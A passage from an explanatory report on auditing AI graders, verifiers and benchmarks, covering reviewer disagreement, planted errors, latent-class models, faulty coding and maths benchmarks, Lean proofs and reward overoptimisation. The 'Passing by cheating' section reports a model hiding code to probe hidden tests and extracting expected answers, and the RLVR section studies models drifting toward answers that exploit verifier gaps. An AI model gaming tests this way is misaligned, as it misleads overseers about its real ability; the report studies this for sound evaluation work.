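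### Settling disagreements

If there is a right answer, a more senior reviewer can *adjudicate*, or decide the cases where two checkers disagree. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study in which AI models and people extracted measures of hospital quality from records. In nearly half of the disagreements, the person had made the mistake. Counting every disagreement as an AI error would have considerably overstated the AI's error rate.

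Adjudicating only the answers on which the reviewers and the judge disagree leaves their shared mistakes uncorrected. In the running example, if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the two disagree on about 46 of the 200 audited answers. A perfect adjudicator would overrule the reviewers on about nine of these, which would move the corrected score from 54% to 51.4%. If the reviewers were wrong only where the judge was also wrong, adjudication would change none of their labels and the score would stay at 54%. The adjudicator should therefore also check a random sample of the answers on which the two agree.

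Another option is to have several reviewers label each answer and take the majority. If three reviewers with the error rates above make independent mistakes, their majority passes only 2.8% of wrong answers, and the corrected score converges on 51.3%. But each answer now takes three reviews. When the score is estimated from the gold labels alone, a budget of 200 reviews gives a typical total error of about 5.3 points with one review per answer and 6.3 points with three. With 600 reviews, the errors are 4.5 points with one review per answer and 3.8 points with three. Repeated reviews help once the audit is large enough for the reviewers' bias to matter more than chance.

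Real reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, averaging 5.5 ratings per sentence. One person was right 75.1% of the time on average, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. If five people were each right 75% of the time on every sentence and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority probably fell short of this because some sentences were hard for almost everyone.

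When reviewers reasonably disagree, the team can use the distribution of their answers as the target. If three of five reviewers would accept a reply, its gold label is 0.6. A majority label would treat this reply the same as one that all five accept. PPI works unchanged with fractional labels, and the corrected average then estimates the share of reviewer verdicts that would be positive.

Some teams avoid the problem by having one person set the standard. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends this for most small and medium-sized companies, with someone like a psychologist setting the standard for a mental-health chatbot. This makes labels consistent when quality depends on the product's own standard, but it does not reveal the expert's factual mistakes because there is no second reviewer to disagree.

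### Planting known errors

A team can measure how often reviewers miss mistakes by inserting errors into good answers, recording where they are, and mixing the altered answers into the reviewers' ordinary work.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used this method on code. OpenAI contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the altered code, typically for about 50 minutes per answer. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

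A team can use planted errors to correct for reviewers' mistakes, but it needs to plant many. Suppose reviewers pass five of 50 planted wrong answers. Their estimated rate of accepting wrong answers is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 22%. If they pass 54% of the real answers and 98% of the correct ones, the corrected share of correct answers ranges from 42% to 54%, even before allowing for chance variation in the audit. The team also needs answers it knows are correct to estimate the 98%.

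The planted errors must also be about as hard to notice as real ones. McAleese and colleagues' contractors were supposed to keep only bugs that a language model missed at least once in three tries. The planted bugs were harder to spot, and more severe on average, than the natural bugs people had caught earlier, though that comparison leaves out the natural bugs nobody had caught. If reviewers in the running example missed 20% of the planted errors but only 10% of the real ones, the correction would give 44%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 54%.

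Easy test questions can show that a reviewer is paying attention, but they don't reveal whether the reviewer is anchoring on AI suggestions for difficult items. Schroeder and colleagues gave each worker two test questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed. Workers failed 11.6% of these checks, with no significant difference between those who saw GPT-4's suggestions and those who didn't, although the suggestions had greatly changed the workers' other labels.

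### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

With several checkers, it is sometimes possible to estimate everyone's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Statisticians call these methods *latent-class models*, because they treat the true class of each item, correct or wrong, as a hidden quantity. Dawid and Skene published an influential version in 1979. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with a guess about each answer, such as the majority verdict.
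2. It estimates each checker's sensitivity and specificity as if those guesses were true.
3. It uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct, so the more accurate checkers count for more.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This can work because accurate checkers agree with each other more than inaccurate ones do. If two checkers' errors are independent among correct answers and among wrong ones, the covariance of their verdicts is

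$$C_{12} = J_1 J_2\,\theta(1-\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is again the share of correct answers. With a third checker, the team can isolate the first one's accuracy:

$$J_1^2\,\theta(1-\theta) = \frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}}.$$

Three checkers can produce eight patterns of passes and failures. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers, the same as the number of unknowns ($\theta$ and two error rates for each checker). The team still has to assume that the checkers are better than chance, because swapping "correct" and "wrong" throughout would fit the data equally well.

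Two checkers grading the same answers provide only three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns, namely each checker's two error rates and the share of correct answers. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two checkers are enough if they check two populations with different shares of correct answers. The data then provide six numbers for six unknowns. This method assumes that each checker's error rates are the same in both populations. That assumption failed badly for Fiedler's judges when they graded two different models in biology.

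The independence assumption is the greater worry when some of the checkers are language models. Suppose two language models and a person check answers, half of which are correct, and each checker is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. The person's errors are independent, but the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula above, a latent-class model would estimate that the language models are each about 95% accurate and the person only 85%. The language models' correlated errors make them agree more often with each other than with the person, which raises their estimated accuracy and lowers the person's.

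With three checkers, the false solution fits perfectly, so the data contain no sign of the error. Four checkers provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which is enough to test the fit, although some kinds of shared error can still pass the test. If all the checkers make the same mistakes, their estimated error rates are zero, however many checkers there are. Latent-class models are therefore most useful when the checkers work in different ways, and it is valuable to test the result on a few answers already known to be right or wrong.

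### Work that is too hard to check unaided

Repeated reviews help little when the reviewers don't know enough to judge the work. Giving them an AI assistant can raise their accuracy, but they may simply adopt the assistant's answer.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question a language model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting its first answer.

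Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong. The purpose of an audit is to find the judge's mistakes, so reading the arguments is more useful for an audit than the overall accuracy suggests. In a second study, people were more confident in the model's answers after researching online, including the wrong answers.

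Hearing from two opposing advisers may also protect people from a misleading one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. People and models judged the questions less accurately with this adviser than with two advisers arguing for opposite answers. Many of the human errors arose because the single adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

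Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had more success by giving people only the cases where the AI was unsure. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid ratings that agreed with its final verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. The table shows the results for all 1,918 sentences.

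| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quoted evidence | 91.3% |

The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain could be slightly smaller on new ones.

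What the assistant displayed made a large difference. Search results and quotations alone helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a persuasive explanation could lead people to defer every time.

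McAleese and colleagues found that code reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT, so they helped mainly by removing its false alarms.

When the labels will be used to correct a judge, using that judge or a closely related model as the assistant creates an extra problem, because it may miss evidence of its own mistakes, which the reviewers will then repeat. Assistance that works at first may also stop working. As Jain, Bridgers and colleagues' raters gained practice, even the search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the more leading forms of help made it worse. A team that relies on assisted reviewers therefore has to keep testing them, with and without the assistant, on answers it already knows to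 be right or wrong.

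## How far can an executable verifier replace human checking?

A program that tests answers directly avoids many of the mistakes that human reviewers make, such as those caused by fatigue or by an answer that sounds confident. But people still decide what the program tests by writing the unit tests, the answer key or the formal statement, and a mistake in any of these can affect every answer it grades.

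| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The code gave the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and qualities such as readability |
| Answer matcher | The final answer equals the one in the key | Whether the key is right and the reasoning is sound |
| Proof checker | The formal proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement means what people intended |

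Even a large set of unit tests can miss a rare bug. If a bug affects one input in a thousand, 100 randomly chosen tests have a 90% chance of missing it.

### Answers in another form

Rule-based answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker passes no wrong answers but rejects 10.4% of the correct ones. At those rates, if half the answers were correct, the measured accuracy would be 44.8%. With the language model as the checker, it would be 58.7%, because the model rejects some correct answers but also passes a third of the wrong ones.

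The rule-based checker's errors are easier to correct because its only mistake is rejecting correct answers. If its 4,480 passes are all correct, people can use all 200 audits on the 5,520 rejected answers, of which 520 are correct. The estimated accuracy then has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with seven points for 200 audits without a verifier.

Sending the rejected answers to the language model would work less well. If its mistakes were unrelated to the checker's, it would recover about 436 of the 520 correct answers, but it would also pass about 1,680 wrong ones.

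The team still needs to audit some of the answers the verifier passes, because a verifier that rejects all of the few hundred wrong answers in a test could still accept a small share of wrong answers in use.

### Errors in the answer key

An answer matcher can compare answers perfectly and still give the wrong verdict if the answer key is wrong. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or an algebraic expression, so format disputes are less likely.

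According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, believed most of the flags were right but planned a full human review before publishing new scores. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

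Some of those errors may have been in the questions rather than the answers. But if a third of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores only about 67%, which is lower than the score of a model that makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified uses two sets of tests for each programming problem, both hidden from the model. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other passes on the original code and should still pass after the fix.

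OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution need not have. One problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned. A solution that used any other name failed.
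- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description didn't request. One problem came from a code change that fixed three issues. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests can make a model fail, so the audited problems probably had a higher fault rate than the other 362, and the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 have faults. Even that minimum is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's view that the benchmark's error rate is "relatively low".

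These faults matter more as models improve. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%, so the best model failed about 96 problems. If it failed all 82 faulty ones, only about 14 of its failures would reflect its own limitations.

However, models do pass some of the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one case, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later release of the software. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their published solutions. Passing such a test may therefore show that a model has memorized the original fix, which is little evidence that it can repair unfamiliar code.

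### A second coding benchmark

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. The audit, published in July 2026, worked as follows:

1. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.
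2. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher then made the final decision and classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
3. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinion before seeing the automatic analysis. This review identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher.

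Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken task that the filter overlooked. If the engineers had also checked a random sample of 100 of the 445 unflagged tasks and found none broken, OpenAI could have concluded that the filter had probably missed no more than about 13 broken tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This figure may be lower partly because a task whose tests are too easy to pass is still solvable.

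Broken tasks can also raise a model's score. The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten of those percentage points came from broken tasks. Some of these passes may be deserved, since a correct solution can satisfy an overly strict test. Others may be incomplete fixes or copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

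### Code that passes but that maintainers would refuse

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started with problems that a model often failed, so it was good at finding tests that reject correct code. METR's maintainers mainly reviewed code that had passed the tests, which is a better way to find errors that the tests miss. Some of the changes they rejected were only badly written, but others broke existing code or did not fix the reported problem.

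METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' approval rates were 35 points lower than their test scores before this adjustment and 24 points lower after it.

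Dividing by 0.68 is the same as applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, which assumes that the maintainers never approve a bad change. If they approved 10% of bad changes, the corrected score in the example would be 41%.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, METR had the maintainers review 31 failed changes for 27 problems. The tests had rejected acceptable code for only one problem. This does not clearly contradict OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of the problems have faults. One case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR did not choose the 31 changes at random. A faulty test may also accept some correct solutions.

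The choice of check makes a large difference when METR converts the scores into a *time horizon*. This is how long a task takes a person when a model succeeds at it half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because most tasks in the benchmark take a similar amount of time.

The models had only one attempt at each task, whereas human developers normally revise their code after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented some of the rejections. METR's result therefore shows how much the test score overstates the share of changes that are ready to use, not that the models couldn't produce acceptable ones.

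### Passing by cheating

A model can also pass by attacking the test itself. METR (2026) saw this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

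The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

| Scoring of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Scoring these runs as failures underestimates the model if it could have solved some of the tasks without a loophole. Scoring them as successes gives finding a loophole the same credit as doing the work. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

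To settle which figure is right, METR would have to close the loopholes before running the tasks again. People or another program also have to check how the model got its result, because an honest pass and a dishonest one can produce the same test output. METR could score only the cheating it detected, so even the lowest estimate may include some dishonest passes.

### What a Lean proof leaves open

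A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, so there are no untested inputs. People mainly still need to check that the formal statement says what was intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalised it and forgot to require that the two numbers be prime, Lean would accept a trivial proof.

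Some mistakes are harder to notice. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They formed 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI warned that the results without one might contain errors.

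OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

Lean would reject a proof that relied on such a false step, so formalisation is very useful against this kind of error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which make up more than half of the total.

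We can't estimate from the three withdrawals how many of the other manuscripts are wrong, because nobody has checked a random sample. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. This was one expert's opinion of whether results in one field mattered, so it can't provide an error rate either. If specialists checked 30 randomly chosen proofs without Lean versions and found no errors, up to about 10% of such proofs could still be wrong.

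A Lean proof can also differ from the paper that accompanies it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper's argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution, so the mismatch is probably not fatal. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Even so, mathematicians who read the paper to understand the verified proof were reading an argument Lean had not checked.

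People therefore have to compare the formal statement with the intended problem and, if they want to rely on the written argument, compare the formal proof with the paper. The first comparison can take far less work than checking a proof by hand, because a statement and its definitions may fit on a page or two even when the proof takes hundreds. Mathematicians also have to decide whether a result is new or important, which Lean doesn't test.

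Checking the formal statement is safer if the checker works independently of the model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that, for ten results released earlier in 2026, the model that found the arguments also wrote the Lean versions. A model that has misunderstood a problem could repeat the mistake in the formal statement, and Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. To avoid this, a mathematician could write the formal statement before seeing the model's version and then require the model to prove it.

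### Using a verifier to calibrate a judge

On tasks it can check, a verifier can replace people as the source of gold labels for a judge. If a reliable verifier and the judge from the running example grade the same 10,000 answers, the team can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity to within about one percentage point. With 200 human audits, the margins would be about six points for sensitivity and nine for specificity.

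Errors in the verifier affect these estimates. Suppose the verifier is the rule-based checker that rejects 10.4% of correct answers, and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. When the judge passes one of the 520 correct answers that the checker rejected, this counts as a mistake by the judge. The judge's measured specificity then falls from 0.70 to 0.64, and its measured J falls from 0.60 to 0.54. An audit of the rejected answers would reveal the problem.

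A judge can also use verification tools while it is grading. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a system that chooses the better of two responses in three steps:

1. A language model decides which tools might help with each response. It can search the web to check facts, run code, or use code to check mathematics.
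2. The system runs the chosen tools.
3. A language model reads the results and chooses a response.

If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge instead.

The fact-checking test used pairs of long answers in which one answer contained deliberately inserted factual errors. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the answer without the inserted errors 63% of the time on its own and 81% of the time with the tools. A more detailed prompt, which told GPT-4o to write its own answer first, reached 78% without tools and 80% with them. The detailed prompt alone therefore produced most of the improvement that adding tools to the simple prompt did.

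Three human annotators agreed with the right answer 77% of the time on average, not counting the 18% of cases they called ties. They were not experts, so this doesn't show that the system is better than a specialist.

Across factual answers, code and mathematics, the tools often helped but sometimes did not. The system still depends on language models for much of the checking. One model decides whether the search results support a claim. The code tool can write its own unit tests, and the final judge receives only the tool's conclusion. A misunderstanding of the task could therefore affect both the code tests and the final verdict, so people still have to audit the whole system.

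### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

A team can measure a judge's error rates on mathematics and code, where verifiers are available, but using those rates to correct its grades on essays or advice is a problem with a system like Findeis and colleagues'. That system gives the judge tools for mathematics and code but falls back on the ordinary judge for work that no tool can check, so the measured error rates come from a different grading process than the one used on essays.

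Even if the judge uses no tools, its error rates can vary by task. It may be able to solve a short mathematics problem itself and compare the results. It can't do this for advice with no single right answer, and may rely more on the advice's style or confidence.

A team can test the plan by treating a checkable task as if it were uncheckable. It calibrates the judge on mathematics, applies the calibration to code, and then runs the code's tests to see how accurate the corrected grades are. Afrin and Shihab's experiments tested calibration in this way, because their gold labels came from automatic rules. Applying temperature scaling, the simpler of the two common calibration methods they tried, to a different task usually didn't make the judge's probabilities worse.

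However, these tests compare only tasks with automatic labels, which may resemble each other more than they resemble essays. A failed test is a good reason not to reuse the error rates, but a successful test is weaker evidence for reusing them, because the judge may still behave differently on tasks that no program can check.

Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 answers are numbers that a matcher can check and 4,000 are written explanations. The judge passes 2,400 of the explanations. On the numerical answers, it has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If the same rates apply to the explanations, about 2,000 of them are correct. If the sensitivity is the same but the specificity is only 0.5, about 1,000 are correct. We can't determine the judge's specificity on explanations from the 6,000 verified answers.

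If the matcher is reliable, the team can use all 200 human audits on randomly chosen explanations. If a quarter of the explanations are correct, the team can estimate that share from the gold labels alone with a margin of about six percentage points. For all 10,000 answers, the margin is about 2.4 points, compared with seven for 200 audits spread over the full set without a verifier. If the team is less sure of the matcher, it can move 50 of the audits to the numerical answers. The overall margin from sampling explanations then widens to only about 2.8 points.

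## Can audits keep feedback accurate while a model is trained on it?

An audit covers the answers a model was giving when people checked them. If a team then trains the model on the judge's verdicts, the model moves towards whatever the judge passes, including both better answers and mistakes the judge overlooks. The audited sample then no longer represents the model's answers. The same thing happens when a team reuses old audits for a new model, but here training causes the difference and keeps widening it.

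### How training ages an audit

Suppose 100 of the 5,000 wrong answers in the running example contain a phrase that makes the judge pass them every time. The judge also passes 1,400 of the other 4,900, so its specificity is still 0.7. A random audit of 200 answers would include about two with the phrase, too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

Training rewards the phrase, so the model uses it more. Suppose the trained model gives 4,000 correct answers, 4,000 wrong answers with the phrase and 2,000 wrong answers without it. If the judge passes each kind of answer at the same rate as before, it passes about 8,170 of the 10,000.

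| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True share of correct answers | 50% | 40% |
| Judge's pass rate | 60% | 82% |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| J | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| PPI with the old audits | 50% | 72% |
| PPI++ with the old audits | 50% | 64% |
| Rogan–Gladen with the old audits | 50% | 86% |

The judge is the same, but its specificity has changed because it is an average over the wrong answers a model gives, and the trained model gives different ones. Every correction based on the old audits shows a large improvement, although the model has become worse.

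### Gains that peak and then fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect systematically. The researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller proxy reward models to imitate its preferences. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

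They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the probabilities of a model's answers have moved from their starting values. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. The curves changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the gold score's peak.

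A follow-up asks how much optimisation a fixed stock of human comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If all $M$ comparisons are relevant to the prompt and the KL divergence is at most $K$, the average gain in true quality is at most

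$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2M)\}}.$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. Even someone who knew the best of these answers could not use the comparisons to find a better one, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly with more draws. A thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow at most 5.4. Past the limit, moving the model further from its starting point brings no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

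Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. They found that a curve of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in performance. Their proof assumes that nobody used information about the answers' quality to choose which ones to compare, so it doesn't cover audits that a team directs at new behavior that the model develops during training.

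### When accepted errors grow

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a model trained on a verifier's verdicts will drift towards accepted errors, which are wrong answers that the verifier accepts. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on the results of automatic checks. They divide all possible answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

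Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of answers that are both accepted and correct is $p(1-q)$, but the reward depends only on $p$.

Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of a model's answers and a quarter of those are errors, so 45% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 70% and the share of errors to 30%, the model has still improved, to 49% correct. If the share of errors rises to 40%, only 42% of its answers are correct, even though its reward has gone up by the same amount. In general, correctness falls when the loss from a rising $q$ outweighs the gain from a rising $p$:

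$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots stand for rates of change.

Whether $q$ rises at all depends on how the model's parameters connect the three groups. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the changes to the parameters that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers respectively. Moya and colleagues prove that the share of accepted errors grows exactly when

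$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)\;+\;q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

They call the first term *leakage*. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. For example, learning to study a program's unit tests may help a model write working code, but may help it even more to write code that merely returns the tests' expected results.

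The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. It grows with $q$ because accepted errors receive a larger part of the reward when they make up more of the accepted answers. Errors can therefore speed up their own growth. Negative leakage counteracts this effect, so a small share of errors can shrink while a large one grows.

In simulations with a simple learning program, the effect of training on correctness depended on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

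J is positive as long as the verifier rejects some wrong answers, but correctness can still fall in this way. Rad, Filom and colleagues found that a positive J is enough for a model to improve, but their finding applies only to random errors, whereas this verifier makes the same mistake every time it sees the same answer.

### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

A training run produces a detailed record of prompts, answers, verdicts and changes to the model. Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to find the accepted errors from this record without audits.

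Imagine two worlds with the same verifier. In one, every answer it accepts is correct. In the other, some of those answers are wrong. Now run the same training program in both worlds, with the same random choices:

1. Both runs start with the same model, so they draw the same prompt and produce the same answer.
2. The verifier gives the same verdict in both worlds, because its verdict depends only on the prompt and the answer.
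3. Both runs make the same change to the model and write the same entry in the record.
4. The next step therefore starts from identical models again, and the two records stay the same to the end.

Because the record is identical in both worlds, any program that analyses it must give the same result in both. It either raises a false alarm in the first world or misses the errors in the second. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help, because those would be identical too.

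Even when we know that some accepted answers are wrong, the record doesn't show which ones. A method that uses only the record therefore can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The same record could arise whether one group of accepted answers is correct and another wrong, or the reverse, so a change that removes errors in one case removes correct answers in the other. *Regularisation*, the common practice of penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point, has the same limit. It may slow the growth of errors, but it can't distinguish them from correct answers.

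The proof only rules out a guarantee that holds in every possible world, so a monitor with outside knowledge about the task can still succeed. METR detected GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating partly because it knew which strategies the tasks forbade. A reviewer who sees a program return a stored answer knows that the user didn't want this. Audits provide the same kind of outside knowledge.

### Using audits to change the training

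Moya and colleagues then show how audits can steer the training. Their *projected audit correction* works as follows:

1. The model produces answers and the verifier grades them.
2. Auditors check some or all of the accepted answers and find the errors among them.
3. The program calculates which change to the model would most quickly make those errors less likely.
4. It removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate.
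5. It adds the rest to the ordinary training update.

If $g$ is the direction of ordinary training and $p_A$ is the probability that the model produces one of the audited errors, the correction is

$$u=-\lambda\left(I-\frac{g\,g^\top}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right)\nabla p_A,$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The part in brackets carries out step 4, which mathematicians call a projection.

The projection matters because correct answers and accepted errors often share features such as format, so making the errors less likely can make correct answers less likely too. In one simulation, the correction without step 4 did this at first. With step 4, the correction does not change how fast the acceptance rate grows at that moment. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

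If the audits cover all the accepted errors that the model produces, a correction makes errors rarer and correct answers more common as long as it outweighs the pressure towards errors from the verifier's rewards. If that pressure persists, the proof doesn't guarantee that the errors disappear, but a stronger correction lowers the limit on how many remain.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits but errors in the earlier ones, so the model could pass by copying it. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% answers that it rejected. The researchers then trained it for 20 rounds with GRPO, a common method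 that compares several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction and an audit of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct. Auditing only a random quarter of the accepted answers lowered this to 95.2%.

The run without audits also shows that correcting with old error rates can give badly wrong estimates. If the model's answers initially matched the mixture it had learned from, the verifier rejected 40 of every 70 wrong answers, a specificity of 0.57. By the end, its specificity was below 0.01. A Rogan–Gladen correction using the original specificity would estimate that 99% of the final answers were correct.

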